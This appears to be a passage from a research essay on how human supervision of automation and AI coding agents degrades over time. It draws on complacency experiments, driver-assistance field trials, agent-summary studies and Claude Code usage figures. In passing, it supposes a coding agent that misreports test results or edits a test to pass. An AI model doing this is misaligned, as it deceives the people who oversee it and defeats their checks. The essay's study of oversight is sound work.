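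Evidence from what people checked is more encouraging. In the two groups that worked for two hours, those who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Neither group's checking declined significantly over the session. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but stayed below the level of the group that had seen no failure. Because people kept checking even as their trust recovered, an employer who surveyed the engineer's trust in her agent could miss a useful habit of this kind.

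The setting also made the habit easier to keep. Each time a fault occurred, a red light came on and the aid prompted participants for confirmation, so they always knew when to check. A permission prompt gives a similar cue, but the engineer gets none when the fourth of her ten overnight reports needs attention. The Berlin result on missed alarms is more relevant to background execution, because people had to look while the aid indicated no fault.

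### Checking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues also report an experiment in which some students accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened all the readings they needed to discover the error. Of the 56 students, 42 used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without one. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. The readings were clear enough to identify the fault, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

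People who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings conflicted with the aid's diagnosis. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each as they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people looked at the readings without taking them in.

The 88-person experiment tested this by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asking what the participant had seen. Of the 11 people who accepted it, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 could not recall the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one person remembered the conflicting evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 who rejected it, only 4 could not recall all the necessary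 readings they had opened.

In the earlier formula for missed failures, r is the share of runs the engineer opens and s is the chance that opening a faulty run reveals its fault. These experiments suggest that s depends both on how well the agent hides its mistakes and on how she reads. If she opens every changed file out of habit, expecting to find nothing, r is 1 but s may be low. A firm's record of which files its reviewers open would not distinguish her from a careful reader.

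Doing some of the work by hand may help. In the 56-person experiment, one version of the aid made repairs itself, while the other two left them to the participant. For the most complicated faults, people had to try out control actions to be sure of the diagnosis, and those whose aid made the repairs tended to skip this step. Unlike the other two groups, they also had not become better at keeping the system stable by hand by the end of the experiment, though their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. Doing the repairs did not protect people from accepting a wrong diagnosis, which was about equally likely with all three versions.

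### More hours of training

In *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009) tested whether longer training with automation makes people better at monitoring it. They gave 120 students the same kind of flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues had used. After ten minutes of practice by hand, the students trained with the automation for either 30 or 60 minutes, then monitored it for two half-hour sessions while doing other tasks.

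People who trained for 30 minutes caught 49.25% of malfunctions and those who trained for 60 minutes caught 48.57%, although the researchers had expected longer training to help. Individual scores varied widely, so the experiment does not rule out a true difference of around ten percentage points in either direction. It also tested only half an hour of extra training, which is far less than five weeks of daily use.

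Still, the result fits two earlier experiments that Singh and colleagues describe, in which longer practice by hand did not reduce complacency either. In one, by Sharma (1999), the longer practice improved people's overall performance but not their monitoring of the automation.

This looks inconsistent with Kessel and Wickens, whose participants did benefit from practice by hand, but the tasks differed. Noticing a change in how a cursor moves takes skill, which people learned by controlling the cursor. The difficulty with the gauges was getting people to check them at all, so extra practice could add little. The engineer needs both to check the agent's runs and to recognise faults in them. Writing code may help her recognise a fault in a run she has opened, and seeing the agent fail may give her a reason to open the next run.

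None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether either benefit would last through her thirty nights. Kessel and Wickens tested the effect of steering over the three days that followed it. The Berlin experiments tested people within hours of the failure that was supposed to teach them the lesson. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience with automation usually develop over months and years, and that they had to compress them into a couple of hours in the laboratory.

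## Assisted driving and how knowledge of limits fades over weeks

Carmakers sell driver-assistance systems to the public, so researchers can follow the same people for weeks as they get used to supervising automation. Partial automation controls a car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane, but the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. Adaptive cruise control, an older system, controls only speed and distance, so the driver still steers.

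Research on adaptive cruise control is mainly relevant to whether people remember a system's limits, and field studies of partial automation to whether they keep paying attention.

### Three descriptions of the same system

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave 51 people one of three descriptions of a cruise control system. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems the system did not have. Everyone then drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of simulated highway three times within six weeks, using an identical system.

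With experience, the mental models of all three groups moved towards that of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers who had read the idealised account learned about the problems by encountering them, while those who had read the extra warnings tended to drop from their mental models the problems they never encountered.

Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they met the same problems as everyone else. It started lower among those given the extra warnings but also rose. Among those given the idealised account, it kept falling. Failures therefore seem to have reduced trust only when drivers did not expect them.

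Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also reports how cautiously these people drove. They worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and Beggiato assumed that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised account did so only after the system had failed them once in that kind of situation. Drivers given the extra warnings were already less cautious about the imaginary problems by their second drive.

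In this case, people's mental models became more accurate when they dropped the warnings. But a trouble-free drive looks the same whether a limit is imaginary or just hasn't come up yet, so people might drop real limits just as easily.

### Real limits that never came up

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the owner's manual, which described the system's actual limits, and then drove a test car along the same route ten times in two months. The limits they did not encounter on the road tended to disappear from their mental models.

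Their trust did not decline. It levelled off at a relatively high level after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, following what psychologists call the power law of learning. In its standard form, the level y after n attempts is:

y(n) = y(1)·n^b

Trust then changes by the same proportion with each doubling of practice, whether from the first drive to the second or from the fifth to the tenth. People form most of their attitude very early, when they have encountered only a few of the situations that matter.

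By the end of the study, these drivers' overall level of trust had not changed, but they had a poorer idea of where it was misplaced. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had probably become less functionally specific. However, the evidence comes from 15 people's questionnaire answers, and a driver who no longer mentions a limit might still recognise it on the road.

The engineer might have read in her agent's documentation that it sometimes misreports test results. At the 1% rate assumed earlier for each kind of failure, she probably won't see this happen in the fifty runs she watches, and by then her memory of the warning may have faded. There is about a 95% chance that it will happen at least once in the next 300 background runs.

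Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, although their experiment was not designed to test this. Experiencing the limits may also help. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, a study by the American road safety charity AAA Foundation, drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control improved over four sessions. Drivers who encountered rare edge cases understood it better throughout than those who encountered only routine events. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which people learned from failures during training.

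Drivers don't reliably learn such lessons just by owning the car. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* followed 39 new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months. The groups that knew little about the system did not improve, and some understood it less well at the end than at the start.

How much this matters in an emergency is less certain. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that users' mental models, but not their trust, influenced how they reacted when the system failed. In the AAA Foundation's study of new owners, however, mental model scores did not predict how people handled edge cases in a simulator. The foundation thought its sample was probably too small to show a relationship, and the 2015 study had only 26 participants.

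### Four weeks with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research group, has studied drivers' attention with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), cameras recorded ten volunteers over four weeks as they drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or use electronics.

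IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives corrected figures for this study. According to the correction, drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten drivers, suggests that the second figure has a different baseline. The odds of driving with both hands off were about 17 times those during manual driving, but about 9.6 times those in the first two weeks with Pilot Assist. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time.

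*Rinse and repeat* added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on distractions such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
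| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 25.9 |

In their first two weeks, groups A and B spent less time on distractions with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but in the last two weeks they spent more. An observer who saw only the first two weeks might have concluded that automation made these drivers more careful. The engineer's behavior during her first weeks of live watching could be just as misleading a guide to her later behavior.

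The figures for groups A and B, however, are based on very little driving. The ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total during the highway driving analysed in weeks 3 and 4, so the 24.7% figure represents about nine minutes of distraction. The rise in distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A, though group A's increase in hands-off driving was significant. Reagan and colleagues also suspect that some people tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it. If so, part of the apparent change came from a change in who was still using the system.

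Group C supplied far more data and showed no comparable change, because its members were distracted from the start. They drove more on highways, and their cars had newer software. Their training had also emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. The study cannot separate these causes, though Beggiato and Krems's findings on idealised descriptions make the training a plausible one. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have made people relax sooner.

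A longer study for the AAA Foundation (2023) suggests something similar. Thirty drivers took home cars with partial automation and commuted in them for six to eight weeks. According to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, the cars issued more attention warnings as the weeks passed. The drivers were less likely to switch the automation on in heavy traffic or bad weather. They apparently chose sensibly when to use it but became less attentive while using it. An engineer could likewise become good at choosing which tasks to delegate to an AI agent and still neglect its reports.

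### What attention reminders taught

Many cars with partial automation remind drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. Together, they drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on and received 3,858 reminders.

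Sensors in the steering wheel detect turning force but not what a driver is thinking about. When Autopilot detected no turning force for a while, the display showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added warning tones, then slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
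| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Times the car disabled automated steering | 9 | 1 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned to respond before a reminder escalated, but they also triggered more reminders. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by nine percentage points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

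This looks more like compliance with the reminder than attention to the road. A driver could trigger the sensor without looking up, and in 126 cases people stopped a reminder with a knee or another part of the body. About half of the first-stage reminders began while the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display for a few seconds. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, then returned to roughly their earlier pattern.

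IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if drivers are taught that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

Still, the reminders may have made driving safer. The decline in escalated reminders suggests that long lapses became rarer, and Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away. Several short lapses could be less dangerous than one long one. This remains uncertain because the researchers examined behaviour only within about ten seconds of a reminder and had no comparison group that drove without reminders. The car also disabled automated steering less often over time, but this is even weaker evidence, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases.

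If the engineer's employer required her to tick a box marked "reviewed" on every report, she might just learn to tick it promptly. A question that she could answer only by reading the changes, such as which test covers a new function, would demand more attention. The reminders that Beggiato and colleagues proposed are meant to refresh knowledge instead. A note that the agent sometimes misreports tests could help her decide what to check, but it would not ensure that she checked.

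### The driver is in the car

The main difference from background execution is that a driver is present and can be hurt by a failure. That risk gave drivers in these studies a strong personal reason to pay attention, but many still spent more time on other things. The engineer is asleep at home while her agent works. A bad change may harm her employer or its customers, and she may learn of it late or never.

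She won't necessarily do worse, because she can choose when to review finished code, while a driver has to pay attention for the whole journey. The driving studies are therefore better evidence of how attention declines during continuous supervision than of whether someone will open a report the next morning.

They also do not show what happens when a system changes. After a 2017 update to the Volvos, automated steering stayed on in places where it had previously cut out, and the dealership's paperwork gave little detail about the change. But each of the three groups drove with a different version of the software, so the study did not show whether people revise what they know after an update.

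Fading knowledge of limits is a more direct concern, because the engineer would use that knowledge to choose which reports to open. Drivers given the idealised description could correct their mental models because they saw the cruise control fail. If an agent misreports a test overnight and nothing visibly breaks, the engineer gets no such correction, so her knowledge of a limit could fade even while the agent runs into it every week.

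## Predicting an agent's behaviour after watching examples of it

The engineer will eventually queue a task unlike any she watched, such as moving customer records to a new database. Having watched fifty bug fixes helps her only if she can infer from them what the agent will do with the records. Researchers have studied this kind of inference by showing people part of an AI system's behaviour and then asking about situations they have not seen, for example whether they would take over from the system or whether its next answer will be correct.

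Participants usually answered within minutes and had no other work to do. Their answers show what people can infer from examples, but not whether they would remember what they had inferred a month later or use it when busy. Most of the systems were also simpler than a coding agent, such as game players, simulated cars, or chatbots answering one question at a time.

### Clips of the decisions that matter

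A video of a self-driving car on an empty highway tells a viewer little about what the car does when someone cuts in front of it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that picks more useful clips. It works with agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. For each situation, or state s, such an agent can estimate how much future reward each possible action a would bring. This estimate is written Q(s, a), and the importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

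I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In an empty Pac-Man corridor, every direction leads to about the same score, so the gap between the best and worst moves is small, but it is large next to a ghost, where a wrong turn can end the game. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important states, meaning those with the largest gaps, each with a clip of the moments before and after.

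Amir and Amir tested the clips on 40 people. The test used three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the scores hidden, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents if they picked the better one. Each participant did this with HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random points in the agent's play, and footage from the start of its play. The opening footage was meant to resemble watching an agent until one runs out of time.

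The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening footage, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening footage was especially misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir think this was because the strongest agent took more risks early on, so some participants expected it to lose soon.

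Random clips avoid that problem because they come from the whole game. But most moments in a game are routine, and strong and weak agents handle them in much the same way, so a random clip rarely shows how the agents differ. An engineer who watches only the first ten minutes of each run sees roughly what the opening-footage viewers saw. In the same viewing time, she might learn more by jumping to random points in finished runs, and still more by finding the points where the agent had to make an important choice.

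The most important states in a game can also be nearly identical, which wastes clips. A variant of the algorithm compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant helped participants tell the two weaker agents apart but made no detectable difference to the easier comparisons.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. When they compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent in the first experiment, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out. The engineer's sense that she knows her agent well after five weeks may be unreliable for the same reason.

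### Critical states and when to take over

Choosing between agents is only part of an overseer's job. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, also asked people when they would take control. They call a state critical if a few actions are far better than the rest, and one of their rules compares the best action with the average action. A state is critical if the difference exceeds a threshold t:

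max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

This can pick out different moments from HIGHLIGHTS, as two invented states with four possible actions show:

| State | Values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disastrous action | 100, 95, 95, 10 | 90 | 25 |
| One good action | 100, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 60 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the state with one disastrous action higher, while Huang and colleagues' rule would rank the state with one good action higher. The difference would matter for a coding agent, which could delete the whole project at almost any step, so the gap between its best and worst actions would nearly always be large. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their HIGHLIGHTS measure may make little sense when there are many possible actions and the agent would never consider the worst.

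Huang and colleagues also describe a rule for identifying critical states without action values. They train agents to behave as randomly as possible wherever the choice makes little difference. If such an agent strongly prefers a few actions in a state, it has learned to treat that state as critical.

They first tested how people react to different kinds of error, using the table-tennis video game Pong and 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states, and the sixth was told only that the agent wins 95% of the time. People trusted the agent much less when a set showed it making a wrong move than when every move was right. Trust did not fall significantly when a set left out a situation that should have been critical, implying that the agent did not recognise it. Nearly half of those who saw a faultless set would still have taken over from the agent in a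 situation like one it had just handled correctly.

The main study used two simulated cars that steered through highway traffic. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. The crash rates alone would have given a passenger little reason to prefer either car. But the less trained car failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled well, so a passenger with a good mental model of it would have known when to be ready for it to fail.

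Sixty people saw ten critical states from each car, one minute of ordinary driving footage, or the cars' actions in random states. They then rated how likely they were to take control in nine new situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse car than from the better one. People who had seen ordinary footage or random states made no such distinction.

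This is the most direct evidence here that well-chosen examples can improve oversight, but it has limits. The test combined the answers for all seven critical situations, so it shows that people could tell the cars apart but doesn't show that they knew where each would fail. Most of their trust ratings favoured the better car, but the differences were not statistically significant. People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other participants to take over from either car, so they placed extra trust even in the one with the avoidable failures.

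### What a good selection can hide

Both methods normally use the agent's own estimates to decide what matters. An agent that fails to detect a danger will not mark the situation as important, so the selection can miss the weaknesses a user needs to see. For example, if a coding agent gives time zones little weight, a summary based on its estimates would probably leave them out. Amir and Amir raise this problem and suggest combining estimates from several agents.

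*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that clips chosen by importance alone tend to show an agent's best performance, so it adds criteria meant to reveal the agent's limitations too. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in their most important states even though one is much better overall. To help someone choose between agents, it proposes showing where the agents disagree.

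The best examples to show also depend on how the viewer reasons. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* used computer models of two ways people might extrapolate. A viewer may infer the agent's goal and work out what that goal requires in a new situation, or may expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar cases. In simulations, summaries designed for one kind of reasoning often worked less well for the other. After watching the same runs, one engineer might conclude that the agent does whatever makes the tests pass, while a colleague remembers that it once edited a test in the payments folder. They would then predict different behaviour on the database task.

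Later work has moved from clips towards written summaries of an agent's behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) develops such summaries and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. A coding agent's own reports cover only the run it has just finished, so they don't describe what it would do in other situations.

### From one answer to another

Most users of language models see a model get something right or wrong in their own use, not in selected clips, and then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. It describes how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after they see its answer to another.

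The researchers used an online survey to collect 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change.

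A small language model trained on the survey could predict from the text of two questions which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%). Failure on an easy question lowered expectations for hard ones, but success did little to raise them.

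These are reasonable ways to judge a person. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because students learn that first. Vafa and colleagues use this example to show how a more capable model can serve its user worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model only arithmetic and gets no errors, but trusts the second with all mathematics, and it fails on the single-variable problems.

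Real models made similarly odd errors. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It also correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but, given two actions, one of them a stabbing, could not identify which was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

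To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations would match each one's answers. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, the score for one question is:

y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, while an α of 99 suits someone who requires 99%. The researchers divided the total by the highest score that the model's answers allowed, so a score of 1 means perfect expectations.

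| Model | User demands 50% | User demands 90% | User demands 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes counted for little and the worst when they counted most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

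That conclusion needs some care because at the 99% level all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, a narrow range for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs also came from the statistical model of the survey, not from people who had seen these eight models' answers. And because the researchers scaled each score to the model's own answers, GPT-4 could score lowest and still cause fewer serious mistakes than Alpaca by being wrong less often.

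The size of the scores is more troubling than their order. At the 99% level, wrong answers get nearly all the weight in the score, so a score of about 0.38 implies that people would give a model's wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. This is true for both weak and strong models.

Newer systems have long overtaken these models, and respondents saw only one answer, whereas the engineer has watched fifty runs. She still faces a similar difficulty if her agent's abilities are uneven in ways that a programmer's are not. Correctly rewriting a complicated payment system is good evidence that a human colleague can handle a simple date conversion, but weaker evidence that the agent can.

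### Estimating reliability and noticing a decline

Someone who cannot predict individual failures may still be able to estimate fairly well how often they happen. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined these estimates, varying how long people used a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were. It assessed the estimates' calibration and their sensitivity, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

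Which examples a person sees can also affect their trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses as participants, trust declined over one series of 21 cases but stayed comparatively stable over another. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less even before learning which ones were wrong, so they could recognise some bad advice. Two engineers who use the same agent could likewise come to trust it to different degrees because they gave it different tasks.

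A correct estimate can also go out of date. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how much worse an aid must become before people notice. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. They learned its usual reliability over at least 60 trials. Over the next 100, its reliability either stayed the same or fell, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked every output and pressed a button marked "Failure" if they thought the aid had got worse.

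Tan and colleagues' fitted equations give the chance that a typical participant would have pressed the button:

| Change in the aid's reliability | After 20 trials, initially 75% | After 20 trials, initially 90% | After 100 trials, initially 75% | After 100 trials, initially 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 31% | 9% |
| Down 5 points | 5% | 3% | 68% | 55% |
| Down 10 points | 14% | 14% | 91% | 94% |

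A fall in the aid's reliability from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, yet only about one participant in seven would have reported it after 20 trials, while nearly all would have after 100. Smaller declines were harder to notice in the aid that started at 90% than in the less reliable one. After 100 trials, the more reliable aid had to lose about 4.6 percentage points before half of the participants would report a decline, compared with 2.5 points for the other.

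Tan and colleagues suggest that people who expect high reliability dismiss early errors as chance. But people with the 90% aid were also much less likely to report a decline that had not happened. Those with the 75% aid caught more small declines partly because they were more willing to press the button.

Participants had far better evidence than the engineer will have. They knew the aid might get worse, and they checked all of its work. If she opens a quarter of her 300 monthly background runs, she inspects only 75, and she may not recognise the faults in those. If the agent started failing twice as often, perhaps after a change of model, she could easily finish the month without noticing.

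### Choosing an advisor for tasks nobody has seen it do

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied a choice closer to the engineer's decision to let an agent work alone. In their study, 121 people compared three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, then chose among them for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would do.

The researchers first measured each participant's values with a questionnaire, then built the advisors around the results. Suppose a participant cares more about the people close to them than about achievement, and the dilemma is whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One advisor recommends the party because attending shows care for the friend. Another recommends the party because attending builds a good reputation. The third recommends staying at home because a lasting friendship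 requires not overextending oneself. Each advisor followed the same pattern in all eight dilemmas.

When participants chose whom they would ask for advice, 40% of their choices went to the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. The advisor that matched both their values and their decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%.

For the new tasks, people no longer clearly preferred the dissenting advisor. Compared with the earlier choices, the gap between it and the fully matching advisor shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matching one, but neither was clearly ahead. The advisor people like to consult is not necessarily the one they want to act for them. The engineer may have enjoyed working with her agent because it challenged her plans while she was there to decide, but that doesn't mean it would make the decisions she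 would want overnight.

People were also more reluctant to use any advisor the more control it would have. They chose none of the three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, which included replying to an apology and screening job candidates.

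When participants did let an advisor act, they chose each of the three about a third of the time, roughly as if picking at random. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, since they could open a recap of the earlier advice. They may have wanted different things from an advisor, or they may have been unable to tell what the advice on eight dilemmas implied about screening job candidates. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because participants chose the advisor they preferred but didn't predict what any advisor would do.

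## What Claude Code users approve, interrupt and miss

Participants in the prediction studies judged systems they had just encountered and would never work with. Claude Code users rely on the agent for their own projects, and Anthropic can see which actions they approve and when they step in. Until August 2026, the default settings also gave most new users an experience something like the engineer's five weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), so users could not start a large task and walk away.

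Anthropic published figures on Claude Code users in February and August 2026. The February figures show how people's habits change as they gain experience, and the August figures include a test of whether people notice a dangerous command when the agent asks them to approve it. Both cover people who can see what the agent is doing, so they are evidence of whether users pay attention while watching, and only indirectly of what users do after leaving the agent to work alone.

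### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks these habits among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approve, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic also measured how often people interrupted Claude. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

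After fifty runs, the engineer would only just have left the group of new users. At two sessions per working day, she would need about a year and a half to reach 750 sessions. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 before Anthropic published the figures in February must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. The experienced users are therefore unusually heavy users, and perhaps unusually enthusiastic.

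Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, which Anthropic explains as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The higher rate of interruptions may also reflect "active monitoring" by users who have a better sense of when to intervene.

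This would be encouraging for the engineer, because it would mean people who stop approving each step remain involved and get better at choosing when to intervene. The figures count against the simplest account of complacency, in which people hand over more work and stop watching. But interruptions might rise for several other reasons.

### Other explanations for the interruptions

A user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks permission, but has to interrupt the agent once the prompts are gone. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals rather than add oversight.

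A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that users interrupt a share *a* of turns in sessions with prompts and a share *b* in auto-approved sessions, that these shares never change with experience, and that both kinds of session contain the same number of turns. Then:

0.8a + 0.2b = 5%

0.6a + 0.4b = 9%

Solving these gives a = 1% and b = 21%, so the change of setting could account for the whole increase only if people interrupted auto-approved turns about 21 times as often as other turns, which seems unlikely. If they interrupted auto-approved turns three times as often, the overall rate would rise from 5% to only about 6.4%. People therefore probably do something differently as they gain experience, though they may not be monitoring more closely.

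Experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Imagine that the agent goes wrong in 10 of a beginner's 100 turns and the beginner interrupts 5 of those. For an experienced user with harder tasks, it might go wrong in 25 of 100 turns, and the user might interrupt 9 of those. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but catches only 36% of the problems, down from 50%. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the turns that needed one, so its figures can't show whether users get better at catching problems.

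People who keep using a product also differ from those who quit. Someone who found Claude Code unreliable, or disliked having to correct it, may have stopped after twenty sessions. If people who were comfortable interrupting from the start were more likely to continue, the average interruption rate would rise with experience even if nobody changed their behavior. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first sessions to their later ones.

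The reasons for interrupting say more about what users were attending to. Claude inferred them from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing | 7% |
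| To change the requirements | 5% |

None of these categories is specifically about danger, although some corrections may have stopped a harmful action. The remaining third of interruptions had other reasons. Corrections are still good evidence that people were following the work. A programmer who stops the agent because it has misunderstood a database is overseeing it. But someone can notice that the agent is stuck without reading its work, and a user who has changed their mind about the task hasn't caught a failure.

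The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but experienced users still let 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Whether they interrupt too rarely depends on how many of the uninterrupted turns went wrong.

The greatest limitation of this evidence for background execution is that most turns were short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could watch most turns from start to finish. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Even if Anthropic is right about active monitoring, people must have done most of it at their desks, and the engineer's instincts, however good, cannot help her interrupt an agent while she is asleep.

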